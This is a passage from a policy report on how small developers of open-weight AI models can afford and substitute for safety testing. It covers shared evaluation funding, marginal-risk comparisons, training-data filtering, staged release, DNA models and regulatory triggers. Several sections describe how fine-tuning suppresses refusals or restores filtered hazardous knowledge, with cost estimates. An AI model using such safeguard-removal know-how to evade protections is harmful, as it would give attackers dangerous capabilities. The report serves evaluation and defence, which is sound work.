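Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that money is part of the problem with outside evaluation. Developers could spend less by sharing tests, because writing good ones costs the same whether one developer uses them or 20 do. The average cost per model is F/n + v, where F is the yearly cost of creating and maintaining the tests, n is the number of models tested in a year, and v is the cost of testing one model.

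Suppose F is an illustrative $2 million and v is the $143,100 from the earlier budget. A developer that built its own tests and released two models a year would spend about $1.1 million per model. A shared service that tested 26 models a year would spend about $220,000 per model, or $5.7 million in total. FAR.AI's $30 million would fund that service for about five years. Five large laboratories splitting the cost equally would each pay about $1.1 million a year.

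| Arrangement | Cost | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared testing facility | High to set up, lower per model as more developers use it | Good, if developers can't choose their testers | Slow to set up, then limited by the queue |
| Compute credits | Low, especially on public supercomputers with spare time | None, because developers still test their own models | Fast |
| Common test environments | High to build, low to run | Partial, because developers use the same tests but may run them themselves | Fast once built |
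| Philanthropic funding | Free to the developer | Depends on the donors' interests | Fast to start, but may end with the grant |
| Levy on large laboratories | Small for each payer | Good, if payers don't control the tests | Slow, because it needs a law or an industry agreement |

Compute credits are the easiest kind of outside support to arrange. The European Union gives startups free time on public supercomputers through its AI Factories programme. But many academic groups already have computing time, and credits can't pay for people, the largest cost in the earlier budget. Thinking Machines plans to offer safety grants through Tinker, its fine-tuning service, but these are for work on defences, so they may help researchers more than developers who need their models tested.

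Shared test environments would save small teams much work, but a single error could affect every user, as happened at Irregular. Publishing the set-up code would let many people check it. The organisers would still have to keep the answers private, and a developer running the tests itself could still put too little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

A shared facility could address that by choosing the testers and paying them from a common fund. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them centrally and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory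 met the standard.

Rechecking a model is harder than rechecking a chimney, because two good testers may draw out different abilities from the same model. But a fund could have another team repeat a few tests each year, particularly on open models, which anyone can run. The fund would also weaken the incentive that concerns Bak-Coleman, since an evaluator would no longer need the developer's goodwill to get its next job.

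A levy is the most dependable way to finance a shared testing facility. The US Food and Drug Administration charges companies to review new drugs and can waive the fee for a small company's first application. An AI levy could work similarly, with large laboratories covering the cost for developers below a revenue limit. Eligibility would have to depend on investors' money as well as revenue, or a well-funded startup like Thinking Machines could qualify for free tests. Large laboratories should have no vote on which models the facility tests, because many of those models compete with their own.

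Until such a levy exists, a philanthropic fund could reserve time with existing testers. Ten specialist-weeks cost $80,000 in the earlier budget, so 26 reservations of that size a year would cost about $2.1 million. Developers would apply for a reservation before finishing their models, and the reliable income would give testers a reason to hire more people.

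## What can a developer do in place of tests it cannot afford?

Many small developers will reach a release date without a specialist review or an uplift study. They still have cheaper options. They can compare the model with those already public to help decide whether to publish, keep hazardous material out of its training data, or release it gradually and watch what happens.

### The argument from comparison

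The marginal-risk argument has four premises:

1. A release adds risk only if it lets people do harm that they couldn't do before, or makes that harm easier.
2. People can already download models with some level of dangerous ability, and nobody can recall those models.
3. The new model is no better at dangerous tasks than those models, even after someone removes its safeguards.
4. The new model is no easier to obtain, run or adapt for harm.

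The conclusion is that publishing the new model adds little risk.

Thinking Machines made this case for Inkling. It supported the third premise with its tests of refusal-suppressed variants, and added that defenders already faced models at this level. On the fourth premise, it called a finding of equal capability "important but not sufficient" and considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

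The Apertus team made its comparisons less formally and changed the baseline from test to test. It compared the model's weapons recipes with what is on the web, and its hacking ability with that of other open-weight models.

The third premise is hard to establish because similar scores don't prove that two models are equally capable. WMDP has nearly 4,000 questions, so if two models both score about 57%, the margin of error on the difference between them is roughly two points. On a test with 322 questions, the length of the Virology Capabilities Test, the margin is nearly eight points for models that score around 50%. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows these margins, but a developer that relies on a short expert test still can't rule out that its model is noticeably better than the baseline.

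A small developer comparing its release with existing models should rely mainly on other open-weight models as the baseline. A closed model is a weak baseline because its owner can block requests and close accounts, while an open-weight model with the same abilities gives an attacker those abilities without these controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a release with proprietary models as well as existing tools. The safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models and so has an interest in which baseline developers use.

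### Four objections

The comparison model may never have been seriously tested. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The argument works even if the baseline is unsafe, as long as it is available, because an attacker who can already use it gains little from an equally capable model. The developer still needs to know what the baseline can do, and can find out by running the same tests on both models. For a baseline the size of Inkling, suppressing refusals and running the capability evaluations would add about $13,800 in computing costs at the prices assumed earlier.

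The developer should put equal effort into its own model and the baseline, unlike OpenAI, which retrained only gpt-oss. Putting more effort into the baseline is a worse mistake than the reverse, because the developer may then publish a dangerous model.

Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose each developer releases a model that scores two points above the best existing one, because the gap is within the margin of error. After ten such releases, the best open model would score 20 points higher than the original one, even though every developer followed its rule. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend should change the threshold for release. A developer could do this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a particular year. The comparison would show how far abilities had risen, but experts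 would still have to judge when those abilities had become dangerous. The problem arises mainly with record-setting models, because a model well below the best open one, like Apertus, doesn't raise the next developer's baseline.

A new model can be more useful to an attacker than an equally capable baseline. It may work in a language that the baseline handles badly, interpret photographs of an experiment, or run on a laptop. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk. A much smaller model with the same abilities would remove that barrier. The developer can choose a closer baseline, such as the best open model that runs on the same hardware and accepts the same kinds of input. A new language probably matters more for fraud and propaganda than for weapons instructions, which an attacker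 could translate with another model.

Average scores can hide one dangerous skill. A model that scores 45% in nine subjects and 95% in a tenth has the same average as a model that scores 50% in all ten. The developer should therefore compare results task by task, paying most attention to what Tse and colleagues call bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether someone could cause a particular harm. But if a new model and the model it is compared with are equally capable, 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of wrongly showing the new model ahead at least once. The developer should therefore look more closely at a single high score before deciding to withhold the model.

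These replies work best for a model clearly weaker than several others people can already download. The argument fails for the most capable open model because no other open-weight model is as capable. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend simpler evaluation for releases well below the frontier. They also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a significant change to the training data, the tools a model can use or how it is released.

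### Removing hazardous material from the training data

A developer that trains its own model can try to keep it from learning dangerous facts. The best-known test of this idea came from EleutherAI, itself a small developer, working with AISI and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens for *Deep Ignorance* (2025), some with the full data and others with material related to biological threats removed.

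The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A program then searched the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. In the strictest version, the team deleted every match, which removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase with more scientific text. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the matches from the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. This reduced deletions in that phase to 5.0%.

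The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at Ai2's price. If the GPUs averaged 40% of their top speed in training, one model would have taken about 16,000 GPU-hours, so filtering would add roughly 18% to the GPU-hours. This share is likely higher than the share of arithmetic partly because the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A developer could run that search without renting GPUs, and could use the same filtered data to train several models.

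The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test without showing the answer options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, and they showed no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were small and had no chat training, and standard benchmarks might miss a loss in some narrow area of biology.

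The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one. They resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models whose developers had added defences after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which can undo a model's refusals, did not restore the knowledge.

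This attack took about 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost $136 at the price assumed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could easily afford more computing, but think good training material would be harder to get. They note that WMDP's makers spent more than $200,000 on its data and questions.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using the abstracts. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract.

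### Later evidence on filtering

When the study came out, Casper said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His co-author O'Brien (2026) now worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. The paper had argued that a model with a search tool would offer an attacker limited help, since the attacker could use the same tool directly. O'Brien now thinks this underestimated AI agents. He knows how to code, but still gets a great deal of help from agents that run his experiments around the clock.

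Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to make filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could have matched it with 1/7,000 of the training compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models, but the largest in the study was far smaller than Apertus 70B. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

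In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a less reassuring result from EPFL, one of the universities behind Apertus. They also used medicine as a stand-in and removed medical documents from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning it on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers was enough to make it predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. As a remedy, they adjusted the model once after every 50 ordinary training steps to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. An attacker then needed about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many but still only a few hundred papers.

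The figures of 100,000 and 300 million tokens are not directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers without learning enough facts to pass a quiz. But the EPFL study used ordinary published research for fine-tuning, so the cost of training data may be a weaker barrier than O'Brien and colleagues hoped. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported similarly mixed results for protein models, where filtering was effective and selective but its effects did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

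Developers have been slow to adopt data filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. The Chinese company Moonshot said it had filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but O'Brien thought the results on its private benchmarks looked weak. OpenAI reduced the biology data for gpt-oss, also with no visible effect. Casper and colleagues suggest that success may depend on the details of the filter.

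### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of biology consists of particular experimental findings, such as which conditions make a procedure work. Thinking Machines suggests that a model learns many of these from specific documents and can't easily work them out by general reasoning. A developer that removes those documents from the training data may remove much of the knowledge while leaving the model good at other subjects.

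Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. A programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, and a model needs knowledge of networks and operating systems to be useful to any software company. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones. A model can also practise hacking without documents, because a program can check whether an attack worked. In biology, it would usually have to wait for a laboratory result.

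Filtering is also a poor way to stop toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge. A developer who filters therefore still has to train the model to refuse harmful requests and test its refusals.

A startup that adapts someone else's model can't use this method, because the original developer has already chosen the data. The main danger for a group that trains its own model is discovering a mistake too late. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, when they may have to start again. A trial with a small model would catch some mistakes cheaply. A project like Apertus would also need term lists in many languages, or the model might learn from a French paper what the filter had removed in English.

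### What a staged release can reveal

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and can stop before it publishes the weights. Z.ai offered hosted access to GLM-5.3 between its security partners' tests and the release of the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions.

A more natural first step for a small developer would be hosted access, in which users send requests to a model on the developer's machines. The developer can then see how people use the model. Faults such as Apertus 1.0's breakdown in long conversations would probably appear within days, along with common jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refuses. The developer can correct these before anyone else has a copy.

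Hosting is much less likely to reveal rare and serious misuse. If one user in 100,000 wants to build a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including one. Someone with that aim also has good reason to wait for the weights and work unobserved. A trial in which nobody seeks help with weapons is therefore weak evidence that nobody will after release.

The developer can also keep the weights and let users fine-tune the model on its service, as Thinking Machines does through Tinker. The developer can then learn how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, and whether a particular kind of training makes the model unexpectedly good at a dangerous task. Thinking Machines acknowledges that fine-tuning access allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the developer can still monitor users and withdraw their access.

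Vetted researchers can learn more if they have the weights, because they can suppress refusals, examine the model's internal activity and try training methods the developer doesn't know. But the weights may leak, as LLaMA's did. A developer that wants to be able to reverse its decision to share the model should let researchers work on the developer's own machines, or accept that the weights may become public.

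Publishing the weights brings in many more testers, but their findings come too late to change that release. The developer can still track modified versions that people upload to public sites.

These stages help only if the developer is willing to stop. Thinking Machines says it has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. A small group could write down a few rules before the trial begins, such as a promise not to publish if outside researchers show that the altered model clearly beats the best open-weight model on a dangerous task.

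### What hosting and vetting cost

Companies that sell access to a model already have servers, user accounts and staff who handle abuse. A university or volunteer group would have to arrange all of this for a trial that brings in no money. Hosting costs were one reason Stanford closed its Alpaca demo.

The estimate below covers a 30-day trial at the earlier prices of $4 per GPU-hour and $100 an hour for an engineer. It assumes the engineer spends 80 hours reviewing suspicious conversations and two hours checking each of 50 researchers.

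| Expense | Model the size of Apertus 70B | Model the size of Inkling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hosting | $5,800 | $46,100 |
| Monitoring | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Vetting 50 researchers | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $23,800 | $64,100 |

The hosting figures cover only the minimum hardware, which is two H200s for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one. A popular trial would need more machines or a limit on the number of users. Donated computing would reduce the bill, but the operators of a public supercomputer may not let outsiders use it for a chatbot.

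A group could run a small trial with engineers and experts, as the Apertus project did with version 1.5. Such a trial costs less to monitor than a public one, but participants who want the project to succeed are less likely to behave like attackers.

### Which tests can a developer skip?

| Substitute | Makes less necessary | Does not replace |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with public models | An uplift study or a long expert campaign, if the model is clearly weaker than the baseline | Capability evaluations of both models with refusals suppressed, and tests of new languages or types of input |
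| Filtered training data | Detailed expert questioning on the filtered subject, if the model still knows little after fine-tuning | Tests with a search tool or supplied documents, and tests for hacking and harmful behaviour |
| Staged release | Some manual testing for everyday faults and excessive refusals | Weapons and hacking tests before the weights become public |

A developer that uses any of these methods still has to run capability evaluations on a refusal-suppressed variant. It needs them to make a fair comparison and to check whether filtering worked, and ordinary users of a hosted model won't run them. In the earlier budget, automated tests that included such a variant cost $50,000 for a model the size of Inkling. If the variant roughly matches or beats the best open-weight models on dangerous tasks, the developer should bring in specialists before it publishes the weights. If it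 can't afford specialists, it can keep the model on its own servers.

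## Can a small developer produce a dangerous model?

How much testing a small developer needs to do depends on how likely its model is to be dangerous. The model would add much risk only if it gave people an ability they couldn't get from models already public.

### The case against

The best argument that small developers can't produce a dangerous model is that they lack the money. Ai2 spent an estimated $2.75 million on computing for Olmo 3, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Small developers' models tend to be weaker as a result. For example, the larger Apertus 1.5 model only roughly matched Llama 3.3 70B, an open model more than 18 months older, in hazardous knowledge.

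Small developers lack more than computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5. The Apertus team used about as many for its first 70-billion-parameter model. Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That is close to the 150.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, but nobody claims that Apertus comes close to GPT-5. Moonshot's advantage probably lies mostly in its data, training methods and experienced staff, which a grant of supercomputer time doesn't provide.

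### How far open models trail closed ones

People who worry about open models often point out that the best of them are only months behind the best closed models. Several groups have measured this lag.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared models' hacking abilities and found a lag of four to seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag on a visual reasoning test that uses photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

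| Comparison | Date | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 on another general index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK institute's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| IKEA furniture assembly | 2026 | About 7 months |

These figures are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but its range overlaps almost completely with Kimi's. Developers can also tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, so open models may lag further behind closed ones than the scores suggest.

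A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best closed models are. When GLM-5.2 came out, it scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, level with GPT-5.4, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

The lag describes the best open model at any given time, and companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba make those models, so none of this shows that small developers are close behind. If those companies caught up with OpenAI, a university's seven-billion-parameter model would be no more capable than before, and it would add less risk because people could download something much stronger.

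A short lag does help small developers in another way, because it gives them a better model to build on.

### Falling costs

Training a model to a given level of ability costs less as developers find more efficient methods. If the computing needed falls by a factor of r each year and the price of computing stays the same, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost $1 million after ln(100)/ln(r) years. The table also shows when it would cost $10 million, about the value of the computing used for the largest Apertus model.

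| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the slowest rate. Based on models from 2012 to 2023, it estimates that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% range is five to 14 months. At those extremes, the fall to $1 million would take 2.8 or 7.8 years.

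Six times a year is slightly above the top of that range, but it is a reasonable middle case because a later Epoch study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found somewhat faster progress than the first. The researchers considered the two results broadly consistent.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the fastest rate. Scher describes the blog post as a quick analysis that could contain major mistakes. He looked at the cheapest models to reach each level of ability between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across those levels was 16× a year, and an average using his own weights was 60×. He forecast a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. The fall to $1 million would take more than six years at the bottom of that range and less than one year at the top.

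Individual comparisons can make progress look even faster. According to Epoch, DeepSeek's R1 model of May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, with about an eighth of the computing. Extending that rate over a year would be unreliable, because the two companies may have differed in efficiency from the start and Epoch's computing figures are estimates.

If hardware also got cheaper, so that a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, the wait in the slowest case would fall from 4.2 years to 3.4. But the calculation leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. It also assumes that the small developer knows the efficient methods, and companies don't publish all of them.

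Even at the fastest of the three rates, large open developers have plenty of time to release a model with a given ability before a small developer can. If they trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, and a $1 million project trails it by 20 months or more, people will normally be able to download the ability a year before a small developer can afford to train it. The small developer's model may still be dangerous, but someone who wanted that ability would already have it from an earlier model.

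This changes if the large developers stop publishing weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of its hacking abilities, and a developer might be worried enough about a future model to keep its weights private permanently. If all the large companies did the same, a small group could be the first to publish a model with those abilities. The table then gives a rough idea of how long the large companies' restraint would delay that.

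### Building on other people's models

A small developer can build on existing models. It can train a strong open model further, or train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. The Stanford team did both to make Alpaca.

A later Stanford-led project shows how little this can cost. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at the price Ai2 used. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%.

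The model went from eight right answers to 15 on a contest with only 30 questions. That is still a large gain, but most of what the finished model could do came from its original training, which Alibaba had paid for. The researchers believe the model learned the necessary mathematical knowledge and skills during that training, and that the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to reason at length before answering.

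Distillation also has limits. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the models were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the models copied its confident style but gained little factual accuracy, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

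To find out how much dangerous capability it has added, a small developer has to compare its model with the base model after suppressing refusals in both. Suppose the base model scores 10% on a dangerous task because it usually refuses, but 52% with its refusals suppressed. If the developer's version scores 55% with refusals suppressed, the developer has added three percentage points, not the 45 found by comparing it with the unmodified base model, because anyone could already have removed the base model's refusals for a few dollars.

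Publishing a ready-made version of a model without refusals makes misuse more convenient, which matters most for fraud or harassment, where casual users do much of the harm.

OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible is the best direct evidence of how much more dangerous additional training can make a model. Even with better data and software than most small developers have, OpenAI produced a model only slightly ahead of other open models in biology. But it did this in 2025 and with one base model. A group that started from today's best open model could get further, particularly in hacking, where practice can be automated.

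Distillation from a closed model is the more worrying case. The closed model may have abilities that no open model has, and some of them could pass into weights that anyone can download. Closed models refuse many requests about weapons, which makes it hard to collect dangerous answers directly. But they will explain how to plan a long project or find a fault in a program, and those skills are also useful to an attacker. The developer should test this kind of derivative against the best open models as well as its own base, to see whether it has any ability that wasn't already available.

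### Biological models

The argument about money applies to general-purpose language models. In some branches of science, academic groups make the leading models themselves.

Evo 2, released in February 2025, is an example. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research institute in California, built it with Nvidia and universities including Stanford. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* (2025). Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence instead of the next word. Scientists can use it to write new sequences or judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful.

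The larger version has 40 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, roughly a third as many as the largest Apertus model. On H100s running at 40% of their top speed, at Ai2's price, the computing would cost about $3 million. The smaller version, with seven billion parameters and 2.4 trillion letters of training data, would cost about $140,000. A well-funded laboratory can therefore afford to lead this field, but is very far from being able to afford the same for chatbots.

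Evo 2's developers recognised the danger and trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. They then checked that the model was bad at predicting such sequences, and published the weights, code and training data.

Other researchers have since tested how well this exclusion works. In *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on some of the kind of data that had been excluded. The altered model became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and recovered some ability on a task relevant to misuse, though it did only modestly better than chance on that task. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) also found that further training quickly restored some of the excluded knowledge,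 and that the original model's internal activity already contained signals relevant to misuse.

These experiments measured predictions on a computer, and neither showed that anyone could make a dangerous virus. But they suggest that leaving out data gives weaker protection for DNA models than it did in EleutherAI's experiments with language models. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that an attacker would struggle to assemble good training text about biological threats. Scientists share viral genomes in public databases, so an attacker can collect the data left out of a DNA model with much less work.

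Narrow models can already design working viral genomes. In *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used Evo models to write genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. The researchers were experts with a laboratory, they chose a small and well-understood virus as their template, and most of the designs failed. A novice would have little idea what to do with Evo 2's output. The concern is trained scientists, whom most of the uplift studies described so far would not represent.

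Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI models in which only 3% had any safeguards, though many of these models do something with little potential for harm. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience tried to identify the dangerous tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They assessed 57 of the most advanced tools and put 13 in the category that most needed action. Eight of those 13 were fully open.

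The tests that small chatbot developers rely on are of little use for a DNA model, which can't answer WMDP questions and has no refusals to measure. Its developer needs people who can judge what someone could do with better predictions, and laboratory data to check the predictions against. Academic biologists are more likely than a software startup to have colleagues who can help with this. Comparison with public models may not help, because the developer's model may be the best one available.

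### Small staff, large compute

Some developers are small only in headcount. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, within about a year and a half of the company's founding. Reflection AI, a New York startup founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, followed in October 2026 with a model called Beam.

Reflection has raised about $4.7 billion and signed computing contracts worth more than $7 billion, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection has around 230 staff and spends roughly $150 million a month on rented computing. At that rate, the $143,100 test programme budgeted earlier, which includes ten specialists, would cost the same as about 41 minutes of Reflection's computing.

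Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters, with about 23 billion active at any one time. Its first stage of training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule, fewer than Apertus needed. But Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That comes to seven million GPU-hours, about five times as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3, and on much faster chips.

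The resulting model, Beam, is strong, though not the strongest. It scored 80.1 on a test of command-line work, compared with 81.0 for GLM-5.2 and 90.6 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). FutureSearch ranks it tenth among open models on a general index.

Reflection announced Beam on 5 October, while it was still testing the model for safety, and promised to publish the results with the weights. It released the weights on 16 October, with tools that let users measure how their changes affect the model's safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* is dated November on its preprint site, and it is unclear whether users had the safety results before then.

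The report itself is more detailed than most. Reflection rates Beam's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, which means that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. Gray Swan and Irregular were among the outside testers. For biology, Reflection ran the same tests on Beam and 12 other open models:

| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 | Expert reference score |
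|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 8 | 33% |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 8 | 14% |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 52.0% | Joint 3 | 21.1% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 61.0% | 1 | 31% |

Beam's first place on the pathogen test means little, because the test has 100 questions and GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%. It matters more that all 13 models beat the expert reference. The tests use written questions, so this doesn't show that the models are better than experts in a laboratory. But a startup's first model matched the best open models on knowledge that biosecurity specialists chose for its potential misuse, even though it ranked well below them in general ability. Poor coding performance is therefore not a good reason for a small developer to skip biology tests.

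Thinking Machines reported that Inkling added no meaningful risk but gave no scores for its weapons tests. In Reflection's tests, Inkling came second in practical virology with 55.5%, just behind GLM-5.2 at 56.4%. This fits Thinking Machines' claim, since GLM-5.2 had already been public for a month when Inkling came out.

In two further tests, the models had to use software tools to carry out steps in preparing DNA. Beam came eleventh in both. On the harder one, which involved getting round the checks that DNA sellers run, it averaged 27.9%. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each task, Beam's score rose to 51.6% and its rank to fifth. The best-of-three score would matter more to an attacker who could tell a good attempt from a bad one.

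Reflection also ran a small uplift study. Twenty people without a scientific education each wrote a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten using an early version of Beam and ten using Kimi K3. They had five hours and no laboratory. An expert scored the plans against 14 criteria. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points.

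Reflection's study is too limited to support its conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It had no group working without a model, so it could only compare Beam with Kimi. One of the ten people using Beam scored above zero, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 40%. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and treats the study as one piece of evidence among several.

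Refusals make the comparison harder to interpret. Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests in a separate test, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. If it also refused to help some participants, their low scores partly reflect safeguards that an attacker could remove. Refusals probably mattered less in the knowledge tests. Beam refused only 4.9% of the advanced biology problems, and leaving those out raised its score by about two points. Reflection's account of its biology work gives no results for a version of Beam with refusals suppressed. The Apertus project, which had much less money, did test such a version of its own model for its weapons review.

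Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and it is already training Beam's successor. Few university or volunteer groups could pay for such a trial. Reflection can, but the results will help with the decision to publish only if they arrive before the next set of weights is released.

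## Should testing duties follow the model's capability or the developer's size?

A law that makes developers test their models has to define which developers or models it covers. Lawmakers have four main triggers to choose from:

1. Revenue: the law covers developers that earn more than a set amount.
2. Compute: it covers models whose training took more than a set number of operations (FLOP).
3. Capability: it covers models that reach a set level on tests of dangerous abilities.
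4. Relative capability: it covers models that can do more than those already public.

The choice matters most for small developers. Thinking Machines Lab probably earns too little to meet California's revenue threshold, but it probably used enough compute to train its model Inkling for the European Union to require tests.

California's law includes some useful standards for judging triggers. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the rule is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A testing law also needs a trigger that reliably covers dangerous models, and the simplest triggers do this badly.

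### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these as the most advanced models at a given time, along with any others that have an equivalent impact. The Act's basic test is therefore capability, with training compute as a proxy. Under *Article 51* of the Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold and, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, has wide discretion to decide which models match the most advanced ones.

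Developers of systemic-risk models must run model evaluations and adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues point out that these duties also apply to openly licensed models.

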